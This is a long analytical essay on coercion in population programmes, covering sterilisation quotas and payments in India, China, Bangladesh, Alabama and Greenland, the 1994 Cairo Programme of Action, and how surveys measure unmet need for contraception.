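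Even in the original story, it matters whether the labourer wants another child. If he has four children and had already decided to stop, the payment is a windfall. If he has one daughter and hoped for more children, but has a debt to a moneylender due on Friday, he may agree to sterilisation against his own wishes. This second case is undue inducement, even though the health worker has threatened no one. He will have spent the money within weeks, and the operation is permanent.

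A programme could find out which men want the operation by paying everyone who comes for a consultation the same sum, whatever he decides. A father of four who already wanted the operation would still choose it, while a man who would have agreed only for the money would take the payment and go home. A planner who objects that paying the second man is a waste must want the payment to change his decision.

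The Indian government described its payments as compensation for lost wages, expenses and inconvenience. In 1968 they ranged from Rs 10 to Rs 30 for a vasectomy. Two mass camps at Ernakulam later paid Rs 86 and Rs 114, which Gulhati says nobody could realistically call compensation. The payment scale of April 1976 supports his judgement. It gave Rs 150 to people with two or fewer living children, Rs 100 to those with three and Rs 70 to those with four or more. Sterilising people with fewer children was likely to prevent more births, but they had no more wages to lose than people with larger families.

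People who are paid to be sterilized do not necessarily regret it. In *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*, Bansal, Dwivedi and Shirisha (2022) analysed a 2015–16 national survey and found that women who had received compensation were 33 per cent less likely to report regret than those who had not. This is evidence against the view that paid clients are typically victims. It does not show how many would have refused without the money, and women may come to accept a choice they made reluctantly.

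A department that withholds a schoolteacher's salary until she brings in three people for sterilisation is coercing her into recruiting. She has earned the salary by teaching and would normally receive it, so withholding it is a threat on both baselines. Whether her recruits are also coerced depends on how she gets them to agree. A couple who were already looking for a clinic lose nothing by going with her. A father who agrees because she hints that his son might lose his school place has yielded to a threat. A neighbour who goes because he pities her has not been threatened, although the department has in effect used her salary to get him to the camp.

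The teacher's position excuses some of what she does, but not all of it. Kiener explains that a threat can be serious enough to wrong someone without excusing what they do in response. The threat of losing a month's pay might excuse pestering the neighbours, but it hardly excuses telling a man that his vasectomy can be reversed.

### How a quota produces pressure

In India the quotas began with a national goal, a birth rate of 25 per thousand. Gulhati describes how the central family planning department mechanically converted this goal into yearly targets for each contraceptive method in each state. States passed their targets down to districts, then to health centres and sub-centres, and finally to individual workers. Little information passed back up. A worker's targets had almost no relation to how many people in her villages wanted contraception.

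Suppose 60 people in a health worker's area want to be sterilised this year. If her quota is 50, she can meet it by helping people who ask. If it is 100, she will still be 40 short after helping everyone who wants the operation. To make up the difference, she can pay or mislead people who do not want the operation or have no use for it, ask a more powerful official to pressure them, or add invented names to the register. Her superiors need not order any of this, and they can sincerely say that the programme is voluntary.

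Penalties for missing targets increase the pressure. Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, quotes a letter from the chief secretary of Bihar, the state's most senior civil servant. Health department staff who missed their target faced censure, those below 75 per cent of it lost their pay increments, and those below 50 per cent lost their jobs. The worker with 60 willing clients would keep her job but would need 15 reluctant ones to keep her increment.

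When willing clients ran short in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, workers filled their quotas partly by recruiting older men for vasectomies. Official data for one district in 1966 showed that 14 per cent of the men who had vasectomies were over 50, but an investigator who checked on the spot found that the true figure was 49 per cent. In a survey of seven districts in 1968–69, 62 per cent of the men had wives aged 38 or more, five or more children, or both. Many of these couples were near the end of childbearing, so the operations did little to lower the birth rate.

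All this happened before the Emergency, as did the punishment of workers who missed their quotas. Gulhati cites a 1974 study by Elder, which found that managers withheld these workers' pay, threatened them with dismissal and sometimes fired them. Staff responded by telling clients where to get contraceptives but not about the side effects. Revenue officers and farm credit officials became more important to the programme than its own workers, because villagers found it harder to refuse them.

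A target does not have to work this way. *Hidden in plain sight* describes a British scheme that paid practitioners for giving information on long-acting methods to over 90 per cent of women who came for contraception. A practitioner could meet that target even if every patient declined those methods. A study of more than three million health records from 2004 to 2014 found that prescriptions for them rose with the scheme.

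### India's Emergency

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency on 25 June 1975, suspended civil liberties, censored the press and jailed opponents. In April 1976 her government announced a population policy that raised payments for sterilisation and tied 8 per cent of central aid to the states to their family planning results. The policy also allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra passed a compulsory sterilisation bill that August, but the president never gave his assent, and Punjab and Haryana waited to see what would happen. Sterilisation therefore remained formally voluntary during the campaign.

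The Shah Commission, the official inquiry into the Emergency, reported about 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a written answer to the Indian parliament. Sur, using the health ministry's yearbooks, puts the second figure at 8.3 million. About three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies. Doctors carried out over 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade.

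| State or territory | Central government's target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
| India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

Sterilisations went far beyond the target in states where politicians competed to please the prime minister's son Sanjay, who had made sterilisation one of his causes. This suggests that central quotas were not the only pressure. Gulhati writes that chief ministers tried to outdo each other in raising their own states' targets. Sur cites a finding that a state's distance from New Delhi could account for two-thirds of the variation in performance. Kerala missed its target under the same national policy.

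Central and state governments gave quotas to employees well beyond the health service, and schoolteachers and revenue officials gathered people for the camps. Uttar Pradesh withheld the June 1976 wages of over 24,000 health employees who missed their quarterly quotas, and paid family planning staff a six-rupee bonus for each person beyond the quota. Elsewhere, people had to show a sterilisation certificate to get subsidised food, irrigation or public health care. These were threats by the moral baseline.

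Panandiker and his colleagues asked people in the four states why they had accepted the operation. About 72 per cent cited the influence of government officials, 19 per cent had gone on their own initiative, and the rest had followed friends or relatives. Nobody cited the money. Earlier evidence from the mass camps differs, as a World Bank study suggested that payments had helped to recruit very poor men there. Both findings may be right, because men who risked losing their ration cards would hardly have needed a hundred rupees to persuade them. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they did it for money.

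The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. Sur gives 1,778 complaints. Both figures count what people reported to the Commission, though writers sometimes present them as deaths it established. Some of the deaths may have had other causes, and some families will not have complained. The Commission also received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. In Uttar Pradesh, surgeons sterilised 11,434 people with fewer than two children.

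No one knows how many of the eight million operations were involuntary. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether government records separated forced operations from voluntary ones, the minister gave only totals. Gulhati doubted that the whole increase was real, and staff who feared for their pay did have a motive to invent patients.

The role of foreign lenders is harder to establish than the Indian figures. The Capital Research Center says that the World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation in the 1970s. Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024) quotes the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, praising India for acting at last on its population problem. Both outlets are partisan, and neither the loan nor the praise shows that the Bank asked for force. If the quotation is accurate, though, the head of a major lender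 approved of the results while the methods were causing deaths. Indian officials devised the quotas and penalties, so it would also be wrong to treat the campaign as a foreign design. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package the Prehistory of Turkman Gate Population Control* notes that coercion in the programme predated the Emergency.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it, partly because of the sterilisations. Seventeen years before Cairo, the new government rejected compulsion and changed "family planning" to "family welfare" in the ministry's name, but it kept many other features of the 1976 policy. Women then replaced men as the main candidates for sterilisation.

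Sur argues that the sterilisation campaign of 1976–77 did lasting damage. He finds that households in states with more sterilisations in those years used public health care less in 2015–16 and had less confidence in government doctors. To show that the campaign caused this, he uses distance from New Delhi as a stand-in for exposure to the campaign. This works only if distance does not affect health care in some other way. He checks several ways it might, but with so few states the causal claim remains uncertain.

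### China and Bangladesh

China went further than India because the state openly claimed authority over the number of births. From 1980 the government pressed most couples to stop at one child, and local officials punished unauthorised births with fines and the loss of jobs or benefits. In 1983 a national campaign under the family planning minister, Qian Xinzhong, called for IUDs for women with one child, sterilisation for couples with two or more, and abortion of unauthorised pregnancies. Official health statistics record about 20 million sterilisations that year, mostly of women. The leadership eased the campaign in 1984. Removing an IUD without permission was an offence, and the standard steel ring had no string, so a woman could not easily take it out herself.

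Forced operations were coercion on any view, but a defender of fines for an extra child might say they are no more coercive than fines for dumping rubbish. On views like Wertheimer's, a legitimate threat does not coerce, so whether the fines are coercive depends on whether a government may limit births at all. If couples have a right to decide how many children to have, the fines are coercive.

In Bangladesh the government relied mainly on payments. In the mid-1980s it gave 175 taka to each person who accepted sterilisation, with a sari for women or a lungi, a wrapped garment, for men. It also paid a fee to whoever brought the client in. USAID met much of the cost, on the understanding that the money was compensation, not an incentive. The labourer's case applies here, and there was a further problem because recruiters earned nothing from clients who chose the pill. More seriously, aid workers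 reported that after the floods of 1984 some local officials gave relief wheat only to women who agreed to sterilisation. Hungry families already had a claim to that wheat, so if the reports are right, the officials were making threats.

### Alabama and Greenland

In June 1973 staff of a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee Relf, aged 14, and Mary Alice Relf, aged 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed with an X, believing she was agreeing to contraceptive injections. The family sued, and in 1974 federal judge Gerhard Gesell found that doctors had sterilised minors with federal money and that an unknown number of poor people had agreed to the operation under threat of losing welfare benefits. He ordered that patients be told at the outset that they would not lose their benefits if they refused. The Relfs' case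 involved deception and missing consent, but the threats to other patients were of the same kind as India's conditional rations.

From the 1960s, doctors in the Danish health service in Greenland fitted IUDs in Inuit women and girls, often without asking them. *Repairing and Re-pairing* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) summarises the historical investigation that the Danish and Greenlandic governments jointly commissioned. By the end of 1970, doctors had fitted at least 4,070 women and girls, about half of Greenland's women and girls of childbearing age, and some were only 12. Most of the 354 women who gave testimony said that they had not consented, but the share among all 4,070 is unknown because women with a grievance were more likely to come forward. Still, a girl of 12 could hardly have given valid consent, and a woman who does not know that she has an IUD cannot ask to have it removed.

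The four members of a second inquiry, appointed by Greenland's government, disagreed about whether Denmark's conduct could amount to genocide, but not about the lack of consent. Two rejected the idea of genocide. The other two thought that only a court with access to all the evidence could decide. They also saw an argument that Denmark had failed in its duty to prevent genocide. Greenland's government published both reports in August 2026 and endorsed the second.

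### Were the abuses exceptions?

Potts argues that the family planning movement was overwhelmingly voluntary and that episodes such as India's were aberrations. He calls Gandhi's measures loathsome, and had already warned in a 1969 lecture that talk of incentives was drifting towards compulsory sterilisation. He also points to Reimert Ravenholt, the first head of USAID's population programme, who opposed incentives and thought supplying contraceptives to people who wanted them would be enough.

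Potts considered force unnecessary as well as wrong. In Thailand, fertility fell from 6 to 3.5 children per woman in eight years once modern contraception was available, and in Iran, which had no one-child rule, it fell faster than in China. India also had unmet demand for contraception. In a 1971–72 survey of 120 villages in Uttar Pradesh, nearly half the wives wanted no more children, but only 14 per cent used contraception. Serving these women well would have given a programme plenty of work without pressuring anyone.

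Potts also complains that Connelly treats all family planning as coercive. Connelly's 2006 article is more careful, describing population control as an effort to "persuade or coerce" people into having smaller families. But Potts is right that women who walked into a clinic and got the pill they wanted were not victims, and there were a great many of them.

His defence is weaker for the largest programmes. He credits voluntary family planning with helping 48 per cent of the world's people, including China's, reach replacement fertility, the level at which a population eventually stops growing. He argues that Chinese fertility had already dropped from 6.5 to 2.5 children per woman through "largely voluntary" means before the one-child policy. The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong have disputed this, arguing that local officials were already using heavy pressure in the 1970s.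 Ravenholt opposed incentives, but his successors helped to pay for them in Bangladesh.

Most countries with family planning programmes never had anything like India's sterilisation campaign of 1976 or China's of 1983, so counted by country, the abuses were exceptions. But India and China together had more than a third of the world's people. India also had punitive quotas years before the Emergency, which makes it hard to describe 1976 as a sudden departure from a voluntary programme. Where staff lost pay for missing quotas, coercion was a predictable result of how managers ran the service. It is less clear whether payments to clients were coercive, since many of those paid may have wanted the operation anyway.

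The abuses in Alabama and Greenland do not seem to have depended on client quotas. The patients were poor or colonised, many were children, and medical staff did not think they had to ask for consent. Ending quotas would have helped a villager in Bihar whose health worker feared for her job, but not a twelve-year-old in Greenland.

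## Reproductive health and rights: the Cairo bargain and its text

When delegates met in Cairo in 1994, governments had been arguing about birth rates and coercion at UN conferences for twenty years. Each conference reused wording from the one before, so the agreements of 1974 and 1984 help show which parts of the Cairo programme were new.

### Bucharest, 1974

In May 1973 two dozen population experts met at a Rockefeller Foundation villa on Lake Como to discuss foreign aid for family planning. All were men, and only two came from the Global South, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Some expected the UN's population conference in Bucharest the next year to produce worldwide agreement on lowering birth rates.

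Before the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest, Sweden and the United States led the drafting of a plan that committed governments to controlling fertility. Delegates made more than 300 amendments, and a majority rejected an American proposal to recommend smaller families. Many delegates represented newly independent countries that suspected donors of meddling, and they blamed poverty more on how the world economy worked than on the number of poor people. Karan Singh of India gave them their slogan, "development is the best contraceptive".

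Singh was India's minister of health and family planning. Less than two years later he announced the Emergency's population policy, which let states make sterilisation compulsory. A government's statements at a UN conference can be a poor guide to what it does at home, and that includes the promises made in 1994.

The plan that delegates finally adopted at Bucharest called on countries to respect people's right to decide the number and spacing of their children in a "free, informed and responsible manner". It asked for women's fuller participation in education, the economy and politics. It also asked family planning services to help couples have as many children as they wanted by treating infertility, which a programme intended only to reduce births would have had no reason to do.

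A speech by John D. Rockefeller III, the founder of the Population Council, surprised the population experts most. He called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of the field and for urgent attention to the role of women. An early draft by Bernard Berelson, the Council's president, had concentrated on reducing birth rates. Rockefeller's adviser Joan Dunlop objected that it treated population as an isolated issue and took little account of views from poor countries, and she and Adrienne Germain wrote the version Rockefeller delivered. Berelson stepped down soon afterwards, citing ill health. In 1975 he wrote to Rockefeller that things had changed, "in your view for the better, in my view for the worse". Rockefeller and Dunlop then went against Berelson's advice and chose George Zeidenstein, who described himself as a feminist, to run the Council.

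Rockefeller may have changed his mind less than Berelson feared. A month after the speech, he took such care to assure the Council's managers of his support that Dunlop worried he might seem to be backing down. His new argument was also compatible with the old goal, since many women at Bucharest said that education and jobs for women would bring birth rates down. Ford Foundation staff took up Kingsley Davis's argument that population policy needed more than clinics. A planner who cared only about birth rates could therefore support schools for girls as sincerely as a feminist did, and the Cairo bargain later depended on this overlap.

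### Mexico City, 1984

By the 1984 conference in Mexico City, many of the governments that had resisted at Bucharest were running family planning programmes, and the main objections came from the United States. President Reagan's government announced the Mexico City Policy for the conference. It barred foreign organisations that took US family planning money from performing or promoting abortion, even with funds from elsewhere. The US delegation's main ally was the Holy See, which represents the Vatican in diplomacy.

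Senderowicz and Nandagiri point out that American conservatives linked their opposition to abortion with opposition to forced sterilisation, and that US aid policy gradually extended the principle of voluntary choice to reversible contraceptives. In 1985 Congress barred aid to any organisation that helped manage a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation, and the Reagan administration used the rule to stop funding UNFPA over its work in China. The United States, the largest donor in the field, therefore had a rule against coercion nine years before Cairo, largely because of conservatives.

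Feminists and delegates from the Global South objected before conservatives did. At Bucharest, they warned of reproductive abuse and of the eugenic implications of Western programmes, but unlike conservatives, they did not control a budget.

The two arguments against coercion also protect different people. A senator who condemns forced abortion in China may see nothing wrong when a clinic refuses an abortion to a woman who wants one. Feminists at Bucharest had treated forced sterilisation and forced childbearing as violations of the same right. Their argument had a chance of becoming official policy only after President Clinton took office in 1993 and withdrew the Mexico City Policy.

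### The alliance

Dunlop and Germain went on to lead the International Women's Health Coalition, a New York group that helped organise the feminist campaign for Cairo. DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a network of feminists from the Global South, was another important organiser. In January 1994 the Coalition helped bring more than 200 women's health advocates to Rio de Janeiro to decide what to ask of governments. Campaigners wanted an end to demographic targets, a say for women in running services, safe abortion, and care for problems that family planning clinics ignored. Advocates often described a woman who walks ten miles to a clinic and finds nobody there can treat her infection. DAWN's *The International Conference on Population and Development* credits Southern activists in particular with the Cairo programme's language on fairer economic development.

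Population organisations wanted slower population growth in poor countries, and they needed an argument that did not remind people of India in 1976. The demographer Rachel Robinson, whom Senderowicz and Nandagiri quote, thinks that women's rights gave these organisations a more acceptable way to present the goal of lower fertility. In return, feminists kept a connection to the organisations that dominated the field.

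The concessions were unequal. Population organisations renounced coercion, but by 1994 few donors would have defended it, and US law already forbade funding it. The organisations conceded more by giving up client quotas and sharing family planning budgets with maternity care and the treatment of infections, and some soon complained that family planning had lost funds. Women's groups accepted lower fertility as a legitimate reason for a government to offer contraception, and settled for a text that did not make abortion a right.

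The Vatican's opposition helped hold the two sides together. Robinson describes the Vatican as their shared enemy, because both sides supported access to abortion. The allies won much of what they wanted before Cairo, at a preparatory session in New York in April 1994, where delegates shifted the draft's focus from family planning to reproductive health. The delegates left disputed phrases in square brackets for the conference to settle. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994), the Vatican and some Catholic and Muslim governments opposed most other delegations over the bracketed phrases. The press exaggerated when it wrote of an "un-holy alliance" between the Vatican and Islamic states, since Pakistan chaired the small group that settled the paragraph on abortion, and Iran and Egypt were members.

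The fight over abortion took up so much time that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin thought people might have called the meeting the Abortion Conference. Consumption in rich countries and the links between population and the environment got little attention, and no donor pledged new money. Feminists and population organisations were likely to disagree on these subjects, so having a common opponent may have helped them avoid an argument.

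In a 1995 article on Cairo subtitled "A New Paradigm?", the political scientists Alison McIntosh and Jason Finkle credited the women's organisations with winning a new definition of population policy that put women's health and empowerment first and played down demographic reasons. Hodgson and Watkins, who first used the phrase "strange bedmates" at a 1996 meeting of American demographers, doubted that the alliance between feminists and neo-Malthusians would last. They argued that such alliances are sturdy when the two movements share some basic beliefs, have the same demographic goal and both expect to gain. In the Cairo alliance they found no shared beliefs, no clear common goal and questionable gains.

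The alliance has lasted longer than they expected, since critics were still attacking it in 2025. One reason may be that both sides want more women to have access to contraceptives. They can run a programme on that shared aim, but it does not settle what to do about women who do not want contraceptives.

### The feminists who doubted the bargain

Some feminists refused the bargain from the start. At a symposium in Comilla, Bangladesh, in December 1993, activists including Farida Akhter declared that there could be no feminist population policy. Senderowicz and Nandagiri report that other Southern and critical feminists also thought it contradictory to rebuild population programmes around rights when racist and eugenic beliefs had shaped those programmes. These critics expected neo-Malthusians to appropriate feminist language for their own ends.

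A programme's founders do not settle what it does now, which is a weakness in this argument from origins. But the critics can make their case without it. Suppose donors support a programme because they expect fewer births, its managers won promotion by reducing births, and its records are counts of contraceptives. A new mission statement changes none of this. As long as most patients want contraception, the programme will look like a service for women. When a patient wants her implant removed, staff will respond to the same incentives as before, and she may find it harder to get anyone to listen because women's groups have endorsed the programme.

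Betsy Hartmann, an American writer who had lived in a Bangladeshi village in the mid-1970s, similarly predicted that unless governments tackled inequality, the Cairo compromises would serve as an attractive cover for neo-Malthusian aims. She did not object to lower birth rates themselves. According to a Fifth Estate review of her book on population control, she believed that the way to a stable population was also the way to human well-being. She thought women's freedom could lead to smaller families, but that a programme designed to reduce family size would put that freedom at risk.

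Bangladesh's experience supports both the critics and their opponents. By the end of the 1970s Germain was running the Ford Foundation's population programme there, which was funding groups led by local women. Male demographers had designed the programme to limit population growth, and it had changed a great deal in a few years, so the claim that such programmes cannot change is too strong. Yet the change at one foundation did not alter what health workers elsewhere in the country had to deliver. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi government was still using American money to pay people to accept sterilisation.

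Rosalind Petchesky, by contrast, called the Cairo programme an "almost feminist vision" but thought it could not be achieved under the ordinary model of economic development, which the programme left in place. Paragraph 7.26, in which delegates encouraged health services to recover costs from patients where appropriate, illustrates her point. Delegates had asked elsewhere for services that everyone could afford, but a government short of money could cite 7.26 to justify fees, leaving poor women with a right to care that they could not pay for.

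Petchesky also criticised the programme for omitting racism and colonialism, and the text supports this criticism. In the section on family planning, delegates asked governments to prevent abuses but did not mention that officials had sometimes chosen people for sterilisation because of their race. The complaint that delegates blamed environmental damage on population and not on consumption is less fair. They repeatedly named wasteful consumption as a cause and asked rich countries to take the lead in reducing it, though they still listed population growth as a cause.

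### A text without legal force

The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994) is a set of recommendations, not a treaty. The delegates stated in paragraph 1.15 that the conference created no new international human rights, and at the head of chapter II they made carrying out the recommendations "the sovereign right of each country". The programme's admirers sometimes overlook these limits. Sen (1995), in *The World Programme of Action*, describes a decisive move from demographic targets to women's rights, and DAWN's summary of her article adds that the programme "obliges governments" to realise those rights.

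Delegates argued over that sentence about sovereignty until 12 September, the day before the conference ended. It lets each country follow its own laws, development priorities and religious values, but requires conformity with universally recognised human rights. Fred Sai of Ghana, who chaired the main negotiations, told the closing session that governments need not implement anything contrary to their laws and religious values. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, he did not mention the human rights requirement. Without that requirement, a government could defend forced sterilisation by legalising it.

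The Cairo programme created no legal obligations, so campaigners could quote it as a detailed public standard but could not enforce it in court. Legal obligations came mainly from the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which requires member states to give women the same right as men to decide freely on the number and spacing of their children.

### Reproductive health and reproductive rights

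In paragraph 7.2, the delegates applied the World Health Organization's definition of health, complete well-being and not just the absence of disease, to reproduction. They included a safe and satisfying sex life, the ability to have children, and the freedom to decide "if, when and how often to do so". The care called for in paragraph 7.6 covers pregnancy and childbirth, infertility, infections and sexual health as well as contraception. The 1974 plan had already mentioned infertility and maternal health, but making family planning one part of a wider service for the patient's own health was new.

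The delegates argued longest about the phrase "fertility regulation". Several governments suspected that it included abortion, and the World Health Organization, when asked, confirmed that its working definition did. The delegates replaced the phrase with a right to family planning methods of one's choice and to other methods of regulating fertility "which are not against the law". The methods a woman could claim a right to therefore depended on the law where she lived. The deadline was not firm either, since countries "should strive" to make reproductive health care available to everyone by 2015.

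Paragraph 7.3 defines reproductive rights, which delegates said were human rights already recognised in national laws and international documents. It gives "all couples and individuals" the right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when, with the knowledge and services they need to do so. More than 70 delegates spoke about the paragraph on 10 September. Many from Central American and Muslim countries wanted to delete "individuals", which they thought endorsed sex outside marriage. Zimbabwe's delegate replied that without individual rights nobody would have a right to remain celibate, and he doubted that the Holy See would welcome that. The chair pointed out that the phrase had been accepted since Bucharest.

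The right was already twenty years old in 1994. Delegates added the name "reproductive rights", a link to the highest attainable standard of sexual and reproductive health, and an explicit right to make these decisions "free of discrimination, coercion and violence". Given the history of the 1970s, that last phrase is the most important in the paragraph.

The delegates also kept a qualification from 1974, that people using their right should consider the needs of their children and "their responsibilities towards the community". A feminist could accept this as ordinary moral advice, but a family planning official could use it to tell a mother of two that a responsible woman would stop having children, and the paragraph does not specify who decides what the community needs.

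The word "coercion" is just as open to interpretation. When delegates discussed the principles in chapter II, China proposed banning "any form of coercion" instead of listing particular forms, and the final version of Principle 8 does this. A list would have been harder to evade, although the general ban sounds stricter. The programme does not define coercion, so a government that fined couples for a second child could endorse the principle and deny that it covered fines.

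### Demographic goals without client quotas

Paragraph 7.12 matters most for how clinics are run. Delegates made free and informed choice by couples and individuals the aim of family planning programmes and ruled out coercion. Governments could keep demographic goals but were not to impose them on providers as "targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients".

The ban on quotas was the largest practical change in the programme. Delegates named the management practice that had pushed health workers in India to recruit unwilling people, whereas the right to choose and the objection to coercion were not new. They were careful to forbid only quotas, not the goal of fewer births, which a minister can still pursue by opening clinics, training midwives and keeping girls at school.

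Programmes can get round the ban because it covers quotas for recruiting clients, but not a district's "expected" number of users or a bonus for each operation. Paragraph 7.23 calls for programmes to give more weight to patients' views of the service while still counting results. It also calls for treatment of side effects. The section on family planning never mentions removing an IUD or implant on request, although the principle of free choice in paragraph 7.12 implies it.

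Delegates criticized payments more mildly. They observed that most schemes of incentives and disincentives had changed fertility only slightly and that some had backfired. In paragraph 7.22 they encouraged governments to rely mostly on education and voluntary measures instead. They objected that payments do not work well, not that they might wrong the people who take them, so a government could answer the objection with evidence that its scheme worked.

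### Slower growth

Readers who think that Cairo ended population control can point to paragraph 1.12, where delegates listed the programme's main objectives as economic growth, education, gender equality, fewer deaths among mothers and children, and universal access to reproductive health services. The list gives no figure for fertility or population size and does not mention slower population growth.

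The wish for slower growth also appears elsewhere in the text. In paragraph 3.14 delegates described efforts to slow population growth, reduce poverty and protect the environment as "mutually reinforcing". They thought stabilising fertility even ten years sooner could noticeably improve the quality of life. In paragraph 1.11 they called early stabilisation of the world's population a crucial contribution to sustainable development.

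In some of these passages, delegates described slower growth as a result they expected. In paragraph 1.4 they gave the UN's medium projections, 7.5 billion people in 2015 and 9.8 billion in 2050, and predicted that the programme would keep the world's population below them. This prediction does not show that slower growth was the programme's purpose, just as a hospital that treats infertility might expect births to rise without having a higher birth rate as its goal.

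Unlike the list in paragraph 1.12, paragraph 6.3 made it an *objective* to help countries complete the demographic transition to low birth rates "as soon as possible" where population growth was out of balance with other goals. If every woman in such a country had the services she wanted but the birth rate stayed high, the programme would have met the goals in paragraph 1.12 without meeting the objective in 6.3.

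The neo-Malthusian aim therefore survived, but on the condition that countries fully respect human rights. Delegates included this condition in paragraph 6.3 and again in 6.4, where they also called on countries to reduce poverty, improve women's status, and provide schooling and health care. They set no numerical goal for any country's birth rate and left each government to judge whether its population was growing too fast.

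### Abortion

Paragraph 8.25 is the only part of the programme that governments negotiated in all six official UN languages. It opens with a rule they had already accepted in Mexico City, that nobody should promote abortion as a method of family planning.

The dispute in Cairo was over the words "legal abortion". Guatemala's delegate compared the phrase to legal robbery, while Zambia's called it a "rock bottom" compromise. The working group led by Pakistan avoided it by writing that where abortion "is not against the law", it should be safe. Caribbean countries, the United States and Kenya wanted to discourage governments from punishing women for having abortions, but the final text does not mention punishment.

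The new part is about women's health. Delegates called unsafe abortion a major public health concern and wanted every woman with complications to have good treatment, whatever the law. Under this paragraph, a hospital should treat a woman who is bleeding after an illegal abortion and offer her contraception afterwards. The hospital need not have provided the abortion, and she could still be arrested. Only each country could change its own abortion law.

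Some delegations did not fully accept even this text. The Holy See joined the consensus on the principles and several chapters, but not on the two chapters on reproductive health and abortion. Several Latin American governments recorded that they did not accept abortion as part of reproductive health, and some Muslim governments said they would apply the programme according to Islamic law.

### How the text supports both readings

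Amref's *ICPD POA summary* (2024) describes the programme as meeting the needs of individuals "rather than" achieving demographic targets. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy's *The Cairo Conference* calls the meeting a watershed that put women at the centre of population discussions. Paragraphs 1.12, 7.3 and 7.12 support both descriptions, but "rather than" overstates the change. Delegates kept demographic goals for governments and withdrew them only from clinics.

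Senderowicz and Nandagiri rely on paragraph 3.14 to show that neo-Malthusian values survived, though paragraph 6.3 could have strengthened their case. The introduction to a later edition of the United Nations' *Programme of Action adopted at the International Conference on Population and Development* also describes women's empowerment as both an end in itself and a key to improving life for everyone, so a donor who cares about only one of these can endorse both.

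Critics are right that the Cairo programme kept the old aim of lowering birth rates, but the delegates put a patient's choice first wherever meeting a birth-rate goal would require pressuring her. The weakness is that no one had to enforce this priority.

Delegates could avoid the hardest case, in which women want more children than their government wants them to have, because they believed that many women wanted fewer than they were having. They estimated that 120 million more women would use modern contraception if they had better information, affordable services and more support from their families, and they told governments to base their family planning goals on this unmet need. Serving these women would both respect their wishes and slow population growth. But in a district where women want five children and the government wants them to have three, a clinic could meet every woman's need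 for contraception and the government would still miss its goal. Under the Cairo programme, the government may build schools and try to change what women want, but it should not give the clinic a quota. It could still pay couples to stop at three, because delegates discouraged such payments but did not forbid them.

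## Unmet need and user targets: what programmes measured after Cairo

After health ministries and donors gave up quotas, they still needed a number to plan by and to justify their spending. The Cairo delegates had pointed them to unmet need, the share of women who could become pregnant and want to delay or stop having children, but use no contraception. It became one of the most widely cited figures in family planning. Surveys count all women who fit this definition, including those who have never asked for contraceptives, although the name suggests women who asked and went without.

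### How surveys count unmet need

In the 1970s, researchers noticed that many women said they did not want a child soon but used no contraception. In 1978 the American demographer Charles Westoff called this gap unmet need. He inferred the need from what women said about having children. Senderowicz and Maloney (2022), in *Supply-Side Versus Demand-Side Unmet Need*, point out that he did not ask women whether they wanted contraception or check whether they could get it.

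Many of today's figures come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview women aged 15 to 49 in poor and middle-income countries. An analyst following the rules in the DHS Program's *Need and Demand for Family Planning* first counts every woman who uses any contraceptive method under "met need", then sorts the non-users by whether they are pregnant or have recently given birth, whether they could become pregnant, and what they say about having children. The table applies these rules to an invented sample of 1,000 married women.

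| Situation | Women | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Uses any method | 400 | Met need |
| Pregnant, or periods not yet back after a birth; wanted that child then | 70 | No need |
| Pregnant, or periods not yet back after a birth; wanted that child later or not at all | 30 | Unmet need |
| Probably cannot become pregnant | 90 | No need |
| Could become pregnant; wants a child within two years | 190 | No need |
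| Could become pregnant; wants to wait at least two years, or is undecided | 120 | Unmet need |
| Could become pregnant; wants no more children | 100 | Unmet need |

Unmet need is 30 + 120 + 100 = 250 women, or 25 per cent. Adding the 400 users gives a total "demand" of 650, of which 62 per cent is satisfied. The UN uses a version of this second percentage, limited to modern methods, in its Sustainable Development Goals.

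None of the rules takes account of whether a woman wants contraception. Speizer, Bremner and Farid (2022), in *Language and Measurement of Contraceptive Need and Making These Indicators More Meaningful*, report that about half of the women with an unmet need say in the same interview that they neither want contraception nor intend to use it. In the invented sample, that would be 125 of the 250 women with an unmet need. The share varies widely by country.

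Many of these women have practical reasons for not using contraception. Senderowicz and Maloney cite a study of 51 countries in which the leading reasons were infrequent sex and worries about side effects, and lack of access mattered much less. The DHS rules count an unmarried woman only if she has had sex in the past 30 days, but apply no such test to married women. A wife whose husband works abroad eleven months of the year therefore counts as having an unmet need if she wants no more children.

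The rules also count women as having their need met when they are using a method they would like to stop. Suppose one of the 400 users wants no more children, but her implant, a small hormone-releasing rod under the skin of her arm, is making her bleed and she wants it removed. If a nurse removes it and she takes up nothing else, she moves from met need to unmet need, so the clinic's figures get worse because the nurse did what she asked. If another woman has her implant removed because she wants a baby next year, she moves to "no need". Unmet need stays the same, but the clinic loses a user.

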